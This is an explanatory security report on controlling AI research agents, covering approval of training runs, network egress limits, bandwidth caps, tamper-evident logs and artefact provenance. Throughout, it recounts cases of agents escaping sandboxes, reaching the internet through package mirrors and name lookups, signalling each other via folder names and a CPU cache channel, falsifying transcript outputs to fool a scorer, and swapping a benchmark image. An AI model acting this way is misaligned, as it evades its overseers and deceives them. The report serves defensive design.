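Reducing the errors that approvers share does more than adding approvers. If 5% of bad requests fool every approver, at least 5% will get through no matter how many approvers there are. If that share fell to 1%, two approvers would let through only about 2%. Approvers may share fewer errors if they see the changes to the code and data, not just the agent's summary. They can also come from different teams and decide before seeing each other's answers. OpenAI's guidelines add a dissent report, in which another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team then has to respond.

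The calculation also assumes that both people review the request. A second approver who approves every request adds delay but no protection. Barrett and colleagues write that the system is "of little value" if approvers have no way to say no, and that an engineer may be reluctant to reject a request from a manager or from somebody standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

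A company starts few large runs, so approvers can spend hours on each. They are more likely to approve requests out of habit if the threshold is so low that they see requests all day. A company can measure how careful its approvers are by occasionally sending them a request that contains a planted fault, with the scheduler set to reject the job whatever they decide. The share of these requests they approve would replace the 10% assumed above.

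### Can an AI be one of the approvers?

In 2024, scientists proposed a red line that calls for explicit human approval, so an AI could not be the only approver, though it might serve as the second. An AI reviewer can compare every line of changed code with the run's stated purpose within minutes, and the risk of offending a manager need not affect its review. As agents write more of the code, people may be unable to review large requests properly without such help.

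An AI reviewer may share the requesting agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. It also reads text that the agent wrote, which could contain instructions to the reviewer or mislead it, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The threat of losing their job can deter an employee from approving a harmful run, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling case for trusting those systems.

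A reasonable compromise is to let an AI reject a request but not count its approval towards the required number. If the AI catches half of the bad requests that two people would approve, the share that gets through falls from about 6% to 3%. The people have to stay careful, though. If they rely on the AI and each start approving 30% of the bad requests that don't fool everyone, the result is

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09) ÷ 2 = 6.8%,

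which is slightly worse than having no AI. Approvers should therefore record their own decision before they see the AI's. For small jobs within an agreed budget, automatic approval is fine.

### Emergencies

Stopping a run should be much easier than starting one. A mistaken stop usually wastes some time and money, while waiting for a second person can let damage spread, so any authorised person should be able to stop a run alone, and so should monitoring software. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Its automatic shutdown had failed in September. Restarting a run should require new approval, because the reason for the stop may have invalidated the old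 one.

Some emergencies require extra access, such as when a faulty update locks engineers out of the cluster. Companies prepare for this with a "breakglass" procedure, which bypasses the normal access checks. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to very few people, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For its most sensitive services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency, except when staff would otherwise be unable to get back into their own systems. Google keeps the keys for this exception offline in tamper-resistant hardware and logs everything staff do with them.

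An AI developer could use the same arrangement for repairs, provided that no agent can invoke it. It shouldn't cover new training runs, which can probably always wait until a second person is available to approve them. The most common urgent case is probably a crash in an already approved run, and the original approval can cover the restart.

### What developers and research centres have published

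OpenAI has come closest to describing who approves a training run. Its September guidelines list the reviewers as the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Leaders responsible for a run are also held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but they may also be under pressure to finish the run, so the head of safety's veto matters most.

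OpenAI's "initial guidelines" cover reinforcement learning on frontier models. The company expects them to change and, according to 卜, was still putting them into practice in September. Nothing in 卜's detailed account suggests that a scheduler checks the job against the safety case that the leaders approved.

Anthropic's earlier *Frontier Model Security*, published in 2023, took a broader position, calling for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical environments, and staff would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. Anthropic said it was implementing this. But approving a researcher's access to a training cluster is different from approving a run, because the researcher or their agent could start several runs during the approved period. Google's account of its production systems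 similarly explains in detail who can reach a service, but not who decides to train a new Gemini model.

In these documents, none of the three companies discloses how much compute a run can use before several people must approve it, or whether its limits count cumulative use. None describes a scheduler that refuses a training job if it differs from the approved request. The companies may have such controls internally, but outsiders can't tell whether software enforces the approvals or they depend on staff following a procedure.

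*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets scientists use coding agents to build and run workflows, which are linked series of computing jobs, on shared clusters. Agents only make suggestions at the "assist" level, act but need confirmation for riskier steps at "approve", and act alone at "autopilot". The default is "approve". The developers have not yet moved any type of action to "autopilot" because they first want evidence that agents can carry it out reliably without correction.

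Every workflow submission needs the user's confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. An agent can edit files freely in the user's project folders, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because it might otherwise change its own permissions. Approving each workflow instead of each job keeps the number of requests manageable. One workflow that reanalysed gravitational-wave data contained 350 jobs.

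The rule didn't prevent a quick repair in one of the project's case studies, a reconstruction of the first black hole images. After two failed runs, an agent found that three software containers were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow, which finished successfully less than an hour after the first failure. This shows that the process can work, but not how well it works for others, because Thareja and colleagues chose the case studies themselves and most users so far have been the system's developers and their collaborators.

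Thareja and colleagues' rule is also weaker than multi-party authorisation, because the approver is the scientist who asked for the work. The confirmation takes place in the agent's own software, and the agent runs with the user's scheduler token, so the scheduler receives an ordinary job from that user with no separate proof of approval. If an agent submitted a job without triggering the confirmation, the scheduler would apparently accept it.

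The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, uses agents to help operate scientific instruments. Du and colleagues, who work there, recommend that an operator confirm any action that changes an instrument's state or can't be undone. They also want the tools to enforce physical safety limits, so a mistaken approval can't damage the equipment. Like the Pegasus rule, this requires only one person's confirmation. That may be enough for a scientist using their own share of a cluster or an instrument with built-in limits, but a run that produces a company's next model affects far more people than the one who requested it.

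## How can an agent's outbound network traffic be limited and watched?

The agent in the fine-tuning example has to read a model's weights, so its permission list can't prevent someone from copying them. Egress control has to stop the copy from leaving. It uses rules to limit traffic out of the agent's environment and checks whatever those rules let through. It also protects outsiders; for example, OpenAI's agents couldn't have broken into Hugging Face without a route to the internet.

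### How the controls fit together

Egress control starts with a firewall that blocks every outbound connection unless a rule permits it. Blocking only known dangerous sites would leave gaps, because nobody could write a complete list of them. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents retrieved data through a public service that takes screenshots of websites, which few people would have thought to block.

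The company then adds an allowlist of permitted destinations. The fine-tuning agent's sandbox needs only the data store, the checkpoint store, the package mirror, the job scheduler and the token service, all of which are inside the company. Outside destinations need more care because one website often does several things. A code-hosting site allows uploads as well as downloads, and some sites run programs that users supply. In May, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a permitted web service and set up a relay there that fetched pages from other sites for them. An allowlist entry should therefore specify which part of a site the agent may use and whether it may only download. Even a download request sends some information out, because the requested address can contain text that the site's owner can read.

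A basic firewall can check little more than the numerical addresses of the machines at either end of a connection, and many websites share addresses or change them. The company therefore sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a separate machine that makes connections for the sandbox. The proxy can check the name of the site, the type of request and which job made it.

The agent must not be able to configure the proxy or bypass it. Programs often use a proxy only because of a setting on their own machine, and an agent that can edit files can change that setting. The firewall should accept outbound connections only from the proxy, so that it blocks direct connections from any program that ignores the setting.

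Name lookups need their own restriction. When a program looks up a website's address, the company's name server may forward the query to a server run by the site's owner. The query can therefore carry a message out, and the reply can carry one back, even if the firewall blocks every ordinary connection. This happened in OpenAI's September incident. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese-language report, the model's task was to identify a person from biographical details and clues about a blog. When its search tool found nothing, it used name lookups to contact an outside chatbot. It asked for the capital of France, received the answer "Paris", and then sent the clues, but it never identified the person.

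The simplest remedy is for the sandbox's name server to resolve only the names of machines inside the company. The proxy can look up approved outside sites itself, so the sandbox never needs to.

Finally, the company inspects the traffic it allows through. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can read the destination and measure the volume but can't read the content. If the company sets up the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, the proxy can decrypt each request, check it for things like credentials or forbidden uploads, and encrypt it again before sending it on. The proxy then becomes an attractive target for attackers because it handles all of this traffic in readable form.

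Content checks are also fairly easy to defeat. In July, agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive and split it into five parts before uploading it. A filter that searches for recognisable text would have found none in those files. The destination, timing and volume of traffic are harder to disguise, so a company should monitor them even when it can read the content.

### Why the rules belong outside the agent's machine

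An agent with administrator rights on its own machine can switch off any firewall running there. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, but its attempt to connect directly to the internet failed because OpenAI enforced the block outside that machine.

A single outside layer can fail too, through a software flaw or a careless change. A second layer helps only if the same flaw or stolen credential can't open both. On July 19, agents with administrator rights over one of OpenAI's clusters used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet into the company's infrastructure. If the people who run a cluster can also edit the company's outer firewall, anyone who steals their credentials can open both layers. The two layers should therefore have separate administrators and, ideally, run different software.

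Network rules that are correct now may also be wrong two months later. According to OpenAI's technical report, accidental gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A company can look for these gaps by running a small program in each environment that regularly tries to reach the internet and raises an alert if it succeeds. OpenAI is adding automated probes to test whether its controls still work. This kind of probe would probably have revealed within seconds that the machines in Irregular's tests were online.

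### Indirect paths through permitted services

A sandbox with no internet connection still has to communicate with other systems, and those systems may be online. OpenAI's package mirror became an indirect path to the internet because it fetched packages from there itself. A service can also become an indirect path between jobs if one job can write something to it that another can read. This can defeat the separation between experiments, and it lets an agent that has found a way out of its sandbox share it with others. The table lists common services that can become indirect paths.

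| Service | How it can become an indirect path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | It fetches files from the internet on request, or stores files that agents upload | Read-only access to a fixed set of packages, which a separate system updates |
| Web cache | It fetches live pages or forwards uploads | Saved pages only |
| Shared storage | One job leaves a file that another job reads | A separate area for each job |
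| Name server | It forwards lookups to outside servers | Answers for internal names only |
| Metrics and logging services | They accept data from the sandbox and have connections of their own | Accept records only, and never fetch anything for the sender |

Read-only access has to block every kind of change, because agents can exchange messages through a mirror that lets a sandbox create even an empty folder. After OpenAI rebuilt its mirror in early July, agents began leaving messages in folder names instead of in files.

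Giving each workload its own package mirror is a further safeguard. A message left on one mirror then can't reach agents that use another, and an agent that takes over its mirror affects only its own workload. The mirrors don't each need a full copy of every package, because they can share one read-only collection.

A mirror that serves cached copies doesn't need internet access. A separate system can download new packages, scan them and add them to the collection, perhaps once a day. The agent has to wait for any package that isn't there yet, which is annoying but rarely urgent. The downloading system needs internet access, so it should work from a list that people control and accept no requests from agents.

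Agents can still work together under these controls when the company wants them to. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through a collaboration tool, and a company can record and limit what passes through such a tool. According to 虎嗅网, agents with permission to cooperate in OpenAI's new environment can share specified resources, while everything else stays separate.

Some channels are very hard to close. In one of OpenAI's tests, two agents ran in separate virtual machines with no network connection and no file that both could write to. They still exchanged messages, because the virtual machines shared a physical processor. One agent's activity changed how quickly the other could read certain data, and the second agent decoded the pattern of delays. In most of these tests, researchers had given the agents hints about the direction of communication or the code to use, so it isn't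 clear how often agents would discover the method unaided. The channel doesn't reach the internet by itself, so it matters most when one of the agents has internet access. A company can reduce the risk by never running an offline job and an online one on the same physical machine.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first responded on July 20 by blocking outbound traffic from the affected environment, deleting the private links between that environment and its web cache, and preventing anyone from creating new entry points open to the internet. It then replaced these emergency measures with a permanent design, which its technical report describes.

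Under the new design, research clusters may connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. Technical controls deny high-risk or untrusted workloads any direct or indirect access to the internet. If they need web content, they can use only a cached service. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case.

Two independent layers enforce the restrictions, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Other controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI wrote in its August post that it wants any escape to require more than one break-in, and that it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

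OpenAI monitors approved connections for signs of an attack (intrusion detection), data leaving without permission (exfiltration detection) and unusual amounts of traffic (volumetric detection). This monitoring is important because the package mirror was an approved connection. OpenAI is also adding deception-based tripwires, which are typically fake credentials or servers. No legitimate job would use them, so any attempt to do so deserves attention.

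Refused connections are another useful signal, although ordinary software causes many of them, for instance by checking for updates. An agent that tries 40 different destinations after its first refusal is much more suspicious than a library that contacts the same update server every hour.

The September incident revealed a gap in this design, and OpenAI went further in October. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. 虎嗅网 adds that the restriction covers all reinforcement learning on frontier models. The models practise searching and browsing on large numbers of real pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI made the change because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security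 of internet infrastructure. Kitson reports that the restriction will stay until OpenAI has developed stronger security.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says that frontier training has no live internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Even with "no live internet access", the training systems still have some outside connections for collecting metrics, recording logs and checking identities, and OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes security experts who think that models with the strongest hacking abilities may need air-gapped test environments, which have no connection to any outside network.

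OpenAI's own tests support their concern. The company built a copy of its environment and gave agents full control of the machine hosting their sandbox, to see whether the outer network restrictions would hold after everything inside had failed. The agents also received source code, configuration files and documents about known flaws. In one test, an agent used a connection to a metrics service, which OpenAI had kept for practical reasons, to reach a part of the service that should have been off limits. The agent then got out indirectly by having the service contact an outside address.

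Kitson reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens and that some agents also escaped from their virtual machines. OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It says its monitoring now catches every attempt to bypass its security, but acknowledges that more capable models may find unknown weaknesses.

An agent without source code or hints would probably have found fewer holes. But research agents that troubleshoot infrastructure may read much of the same code in their normal work, so the test conditions aren't far-fetched. The claim about monitoring is harder to assess because it covers only attempts that OpenAI knows about, and OpenAI asked for most of those.

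### How much bandwidth limits protect

A limit on the rate of outbound traffic takes advantage of the size of model weights. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25×10^9 bytes per second, so the weights leave in

10^12 ÷ (1.25×10^9) = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the company limits outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, the same transfer takes

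10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The rate limit gives the company time to notice and react. Suppose its monitoring raises an alert after 20 gigabytes of unexpected traffic, and staff then take five and a half hours to cut the connection, about as long as OpenAI took to begin stopping its runs on July 19. At one megabyte per second, the alert comes after about five and a half hours, and the thief has roughly 40 gigabytes when the connection closes. That is 4% of the model, which is of little use without the rest. At 10 gigabits per second, the alert comes after 16 seconds, and the thief has the whole model in about 13 minutes, long before staff cut the connection.

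A thief could stay below the alert threshold by copying the model slowly. If the system measures traffic by the day and alerts only above 20 gigabytes, someone taking 19 gigabytes a day would have the whole model in 53 days. The company should therefore also track totals over weeks or months.

The limit also has to apply to the whole environment. If each of 100 sandboxes may send one megabyte per second, together they can send the model out in less than three hours. A thief can also shrink the model first by storing its numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the file to 250 gigabytes, though the model usually performs somewhat worse.

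| What leaves | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Compressed weights, 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 2.9 days |
| Training recipe, 10 megabytes | Less than a hundredth of a second | 10 seconds |

Bandwidth limits do little to protect small secrets, as the last row shows. A training recipe, meaning the code and settings used to train a model, may fit in 10 megabytes. Lowering the limit to one kilobyte per second would make the connection useless for most other purposes, but the transfer would still take less than three hours. A credential can fit in a single name lookup. The agent that posted its contest entry on GitHub revealed a new training method in one post. Protecting secrets this small also requires allowing few destinations, inspecting the traffic, and restricting what the agent can read.

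Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced egress bandwidth controls around the environments that hold its model weights. Its systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing a model. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and didn't say what the limit was. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

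To set limits, Anthropic first had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. It found that this also helped it detect and respond to other problems. A company can't tell whether 50 gigabytes a day is suspicious until it knows how much it normally sends out.

A developer has to copy finished models to the data centres that serve its customers, which would take far too long at one megabyte per second. The developer can give these transfers a separate route that research agents can't reach and that opens only after several people approve. Low limits otherwise suit research environments, because most experiments produce large files that stay inside the company and small reports that people read there.

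### When research needs the open web

Most research tasks don't need the internet. An agent can clean a dataset, train a model, fix a bug or test a checkpoint with material the company already has. Even agents learning to browse can usually use saved pages, which also make results easier to compare because the pages are the same in every run.

Saved pages are less useful for practising actions such as placing an order or changing a project's settings, because nothing happens when the agent submits a form. Developers can run working imitations of websites instead. 虎嗅网 points to WebArena, an independent research project with a shop, a forum and a software development site that researchers can host on their own machines. WebArena grades a task such as creating a code repository by checking whether the right repository exists on the site.

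Other tasks need the live web. An agent reviewing recent research needs papers from this week, and one collecting a new dataset must visit the sites that hold it. Tests may also need internet access to be realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that its hacking tests had internet access because a real attacker would have the same tools. After agents misused that access, the institute paused its highest-risk tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work. Anthropic went further and turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Kitson.

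A company can let agents use the live web without connecting them to private data by dividing the work between two environments. A literature search might go as follows:

1. The internal agent, which can read the company's unpublished results, writes a short question. Software checks it for credentials and other private material.
2. A web agent receives the question in a separate sandbox. It can read public pages through a proxy, but it has no company data and no credentials for internal systems.
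3. The web agent saves the pages it finds, together with a summary, in a transfer folder.
4. The internal agent reads the folder. It can't write to it or contact the web agent in any other way.

Neither agent has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, because the one with private data has no open channel to the outside.

The internal agent can still leak a little data through the questions it sends in the first step. If the company limits questions to 200 characters and 50 a day, the agent can send at most about 10 kilobytes a day. At that rate, a 10-megabyte recipe would take 1,000 days to send, but a single question could hold an access key or the main idea behind an unpublished method. For the most sensitive projects, a researcher should write the questions instead of the agent.

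Instructions planted in a web page can also travel in the other direction, through the transfer folder to the internal agent. The agent might follow them, but it couldn't send much back. It could still alter any data it has permission to change, so its write access still needs to be narrow. Software and datasets from the web need scanning before anyone runs the software or trains on the data.

The web agent should also be unable to post, register accounts or send messages unless its task requires it. The AI Security Institute's agent put pressure on an open-source maintainer without needing any private data. A literature search requires none of these actions, so the proxy can block them all.

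## How can logs and research artefacts be trusted after an agent has handled them?

When a control fails, investigators have to reconstruct what an agent did from records on systems it was using, and the agent may have been able to change those records. It may also have changed datasets, packages or checkpoints that other teams still rely on. A company can detect changes to both records and files by computing a hash of each one early and keeping the hash where the agent can't reach it.

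A tamper-evident log is a record that people and programs can only add to, built so that later changes or deletions can be detected. It is useful only if its entries contain what an investigator needs.

### What an entry should hold

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the causes of incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

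Suppose an agent tries to delete a checkpoint. If the log says only that "research-team" sent a delete command, an investigator can't tell which agent sent it or who set its task. A better entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,213, at 14:06:31 UTC |
| Agent | The agent's workload identity, its model and harness versions, and its parent agent, if any |
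| On whose behalf | The researcher who set the task |
| Credential | The token's serial number and expiry time |
| Approval | Version 2 of the task's permission list |
| Request | Delete checkpoint 12 of the base model |
| Result | Refused, because the list doesn't allow deletion |

The log entry gives the token's serial number, not the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use a token they found there. For slow actions, the service should write one entry before the action starts and another when it finishes. If the service crashes in between, the unfinished request stays visible in the log.

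Agents on the message board on OpenAI's package mirror identified themselves by names they had invented, which did not reliably show who had written a message. To trace 100 randomly chosen messages, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents search the transcripts exhaustively. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. If the mirror had recorded a workload identity with every write, a simple lookup would have shown who wrote each message.

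### The transcript and the records around it

The agent's transcript contains what the model read, its reasoning, the actions it proposed and the results it received. It is usually the best evidence of why an agent did something. But it records the result that the sandbox returned, which may differ from what happened. Other systems keep their own records:

| Record | What it shows | How it can go wrong |
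|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Reasoning, proposed actions and returned results | An agent that controls the sandbox can return false results |
| Operating system log | Programs that ran and files they opened | An agent with administrator rights can alter it or switch it off |
| Network log | Destinations, times and amounts of data | It misses traffic that takes another route |
| Scheduler log | Jobs, their owners and the processors they used | It misses programs that started without the scheduler |

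An agent that takes over its execution machine can falsify the results in the transcript and the operating system log, but it can't change what the network proxy or the scheduler recorded on other machines. If the transcript shows a two-minute test and the scheduler shows a six-hour job on eight GPUs, something is wrong. The operating system should send log entries to another machine as it writes them, so that entries from before the takeover survive.

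### What investigators had to work with after the Hugging Face break-in

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't collect it from the company's infrastructure themselves, which made it harder to check the transcripts against independent records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also point out this limit on access in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

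OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered slightly over 90% of what agents did on the message board. Some of the rest was missing because container resets returned agents to an earlier state and erased the latest part of their transcripts. One agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

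The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, often through internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the investigators could test the method.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool records. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and the command had never run. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

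All the falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. Other falsified records may exist, because an early search for deception missed all of these, and a later, dedicated search still missed those of the agent that had started the message board.

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. But the investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a record other than those transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't say that they do. The investigators' finding is better supported because they describe specific cases.

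OpenAI took the simple precaution of recording transcripts by a separate mechanism, so the transcripts were unaffected when many agents edited log files inside their own containers.

The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents analyse the material, including transcripts millions of tokens long. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two datasets. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Better logs would have made some of this work unnecessary, such as finding out who wrote a message and when. Understanding the motives of the agents in the incident would still have required reading their reasoning.

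### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash chain links each log entry to all the entries before it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, credit the method to Kelsey and Schneier. If *e_i* is the *i*-th entry and *H* is a hash function, the hash stored with that entry is

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i),

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on the new entry and on the previous hash, which in turn depends on everything earlier.

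Suppose a log has three entries and someone changes the second from "Agent overwrites checkpoint B" to "Agent reads checkpoint B". The table uses invented four-character hashes, while real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads dataset A | 5c1f | 5c1f |
| 2. Agent overwrites checkpoint B (changed to "reads") | a904 | 17de |
| 3. Agent's task ends | 3be7 | c260 |

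If the intruder leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them will find that entry 2 no longer matches a904. If the intruder replaces a904 with 17de, entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash, which depended on a904, so the intruder has to replace that hash too.

Someone who controls the whole log can do this, and the altered log will be internally consistent. The only remaining evidence is that its last hash is c260 instead of 3be7, which nobody can detect without a copy of 3be7 kept out of the intruder's reach.

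### Why large logs use Merkle trees

Checking an old entry in a hash chain is slow because an auditor has to recompute every hash after it. In a log of 2^20 (about a million) entries of 500 bytes each, checking the first entry means processing about 524 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records. The log hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together. Changing any of the four records changes the single hash at the top.

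To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the hash of record 4 and the pair hash for records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, and combines that with the pair hash for records 1 and 2. If the final result equals the known top hash, record 3 is present and unchanged.

A proof for a log of four records requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one. A log of 2^20 records therefore requires 20 hashes, which makes the proof 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

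A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines this consistency proof for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The method is fast enough for agent logs. Crosby and Wallach's version recorded 1,750 entries per second on a desktop computer from 2007, or about 151 million a day. Signing the hashes took 83% of the time, so a company could speed up logging by signing only some of them.

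Crosby and Wallach also let each part of the tree carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the highest importance rating among them. The summaries are part of the hashed data, so nobody can change them unnoticed. An AI developer could use this to delete routine entries and later prove that it had deleted nothing above a certain rating. If entries were tagged by service, it could also prove that an extract for investigators included every entry about a particular service. Wijk and colleagues had no such proof, so they had to estimate how complete their data was by tracing a sample of messages.

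### Who keeps the latest hash

Hashes can reveal that an entry is missing, but they can't restore it. Companies therefore also use write-once storage, which accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Crosby and Wallach note that commercial write-only devices are secure only if they operate correctly. An administrator may also be able to change the settings, so the log storage and the research cluster need different administrators.

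The company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the system, such as an independent evaluator or a security team with separate accounts and machines. The recipient needs only the hash, which doesn't reveal the log entries. One 32-byte hash a minute is about 46 kilobytes a day. An intruder who takes over the log can then rewrite, without detection, only the entries added after the last hash was sent.

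These hashes help only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach show that a dishonest operator who knows that nobody will check a particular hash can replace the history behind it, so every hash needs some chance of being audited. Laurie and colleagues warn that an operator can also show different versions of a log to different people. Two outside parties can detect this by comparing the hashes they received.

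OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had saved an hourly hash of the board's contents outside the cluster, it could have checked whether the older messages had changed.

### What a tamper-evident log can't show

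A log that nobody has tampered with can still be missing events. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to send audit records. According to OpenAI's status page, that service then dropped 18 types of events from API customers' audit logs, including the creation and deletion of access keys.

A second, unrelated fault kept the company's monitoring from detecting the problem. OpenAI discovered it only in February 2026, after a customer reported it, and fixed it within about two and a half hours. The company could restore some of the missing events from other databases, but the details of who had carried them out were permanently lost.

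These were customers' logs, but the same fault could occur in records of research agents. A hash chain would have looked valid throughout, because the missing events had never entered it. OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type. A company can also compare different logs. If the scheduler started 1,000 jobs and the checkpoint store has records from only 900, the company should find out why.

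For the most important actions, a service can block the action until the log confirms that it has stored the entry. This prevents unnoticed gaps in the log, but it stops work whenever the log is down. It makes sense for copying model weights but would be excessive for every file an agent opens.

Hashing a log entry doesn't make it true. If OpenAI had put its transcripts in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the falsified tool records. An investigator could have exposed them only by finding other signs or an independent record of what the machine had run. Crosby and Wallach add that a tamper-evident log can't keep out junk. An agent could bury one suspicious action among millions of harmless ones, which is a good reason to limit how many entries each agent can generate.

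### Tying a checkpoint to its code, data and approval

The same methods can protect research artefacts, the files that research produces and uses. Laurie and colleagues note that the kind of log they describe could record any binary data.

Protection starts with what goes into a job. A job pins a package by specifying its exact version and hash. The installer then rejects any other file, even if the package mirror supplies it under the right name. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place, so somebody has to update the pinned versions and hashes when fixes appear.

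A signed build protects the software that an agent writes. The agent submits its code to a separate build service, which turns it into a package or container image and signs the result's hash with a private key. Other systems can then check that the file came from the build service and hasn't changed since it was signed. The agent must never be able to use the key directly, because it could then sign files that the build service didn't produce.

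A provenance record is a signed statement of how an artefact was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for such records and for the security of the systems that produce them. At its third build level, the build steps can't access the signing key. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, so an AI developer would need to add details such as training data and approvals to the records.

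In the fine-tuning example, the training platform would write a record containing the hashes of the new checkpoint, the code, the container image, the training set and the base model. It would also name the job, the agent and the permission list or approval. When another team wants to use the checkpoint, the storage system could check it as follows:

1. It computes the checkpoint's hash and finds the matching provenance record.
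2. It verifies that the training platform signed the record.
3. It compares the code, image and data with those that people approved.
4. It obtains a Merkle proof that the record is in the tamper-evident log.
5. It releases the checkpoint only if every check succeeds.

Certificate Transparency similarly aims for browsers eventually to refuse any website certificate that isn't in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. Researchers would have the same reason to keep proper records if nobody could use a checkpoint that lacked them.

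Requiring a log entry for each signature also helps if someone steals the build service's signing key. The thief could produce valid signatures on malicious files, but if other systems accept only logged signatures, the thief has to record them in a log visible across the company, where the build team can look for signatures it didn't make.

If somebody later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, provenance records let the company search for its hash and list every checkpoint that depends on it. Without these records, the company would have to rely on people's memories and old configuration files. Provenance records can't, however, show that an artefact is harmless.

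### What a signature check would have caught

The container image that OpenAI's agents replaced on the package mirror belonged to CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. Starting on July 9, an agent tried to get the mirror to store the agent's own image under the trusted image's name, so that the machine it was supposed to attack would run it. This would have let the agent control the machine and complete its task.

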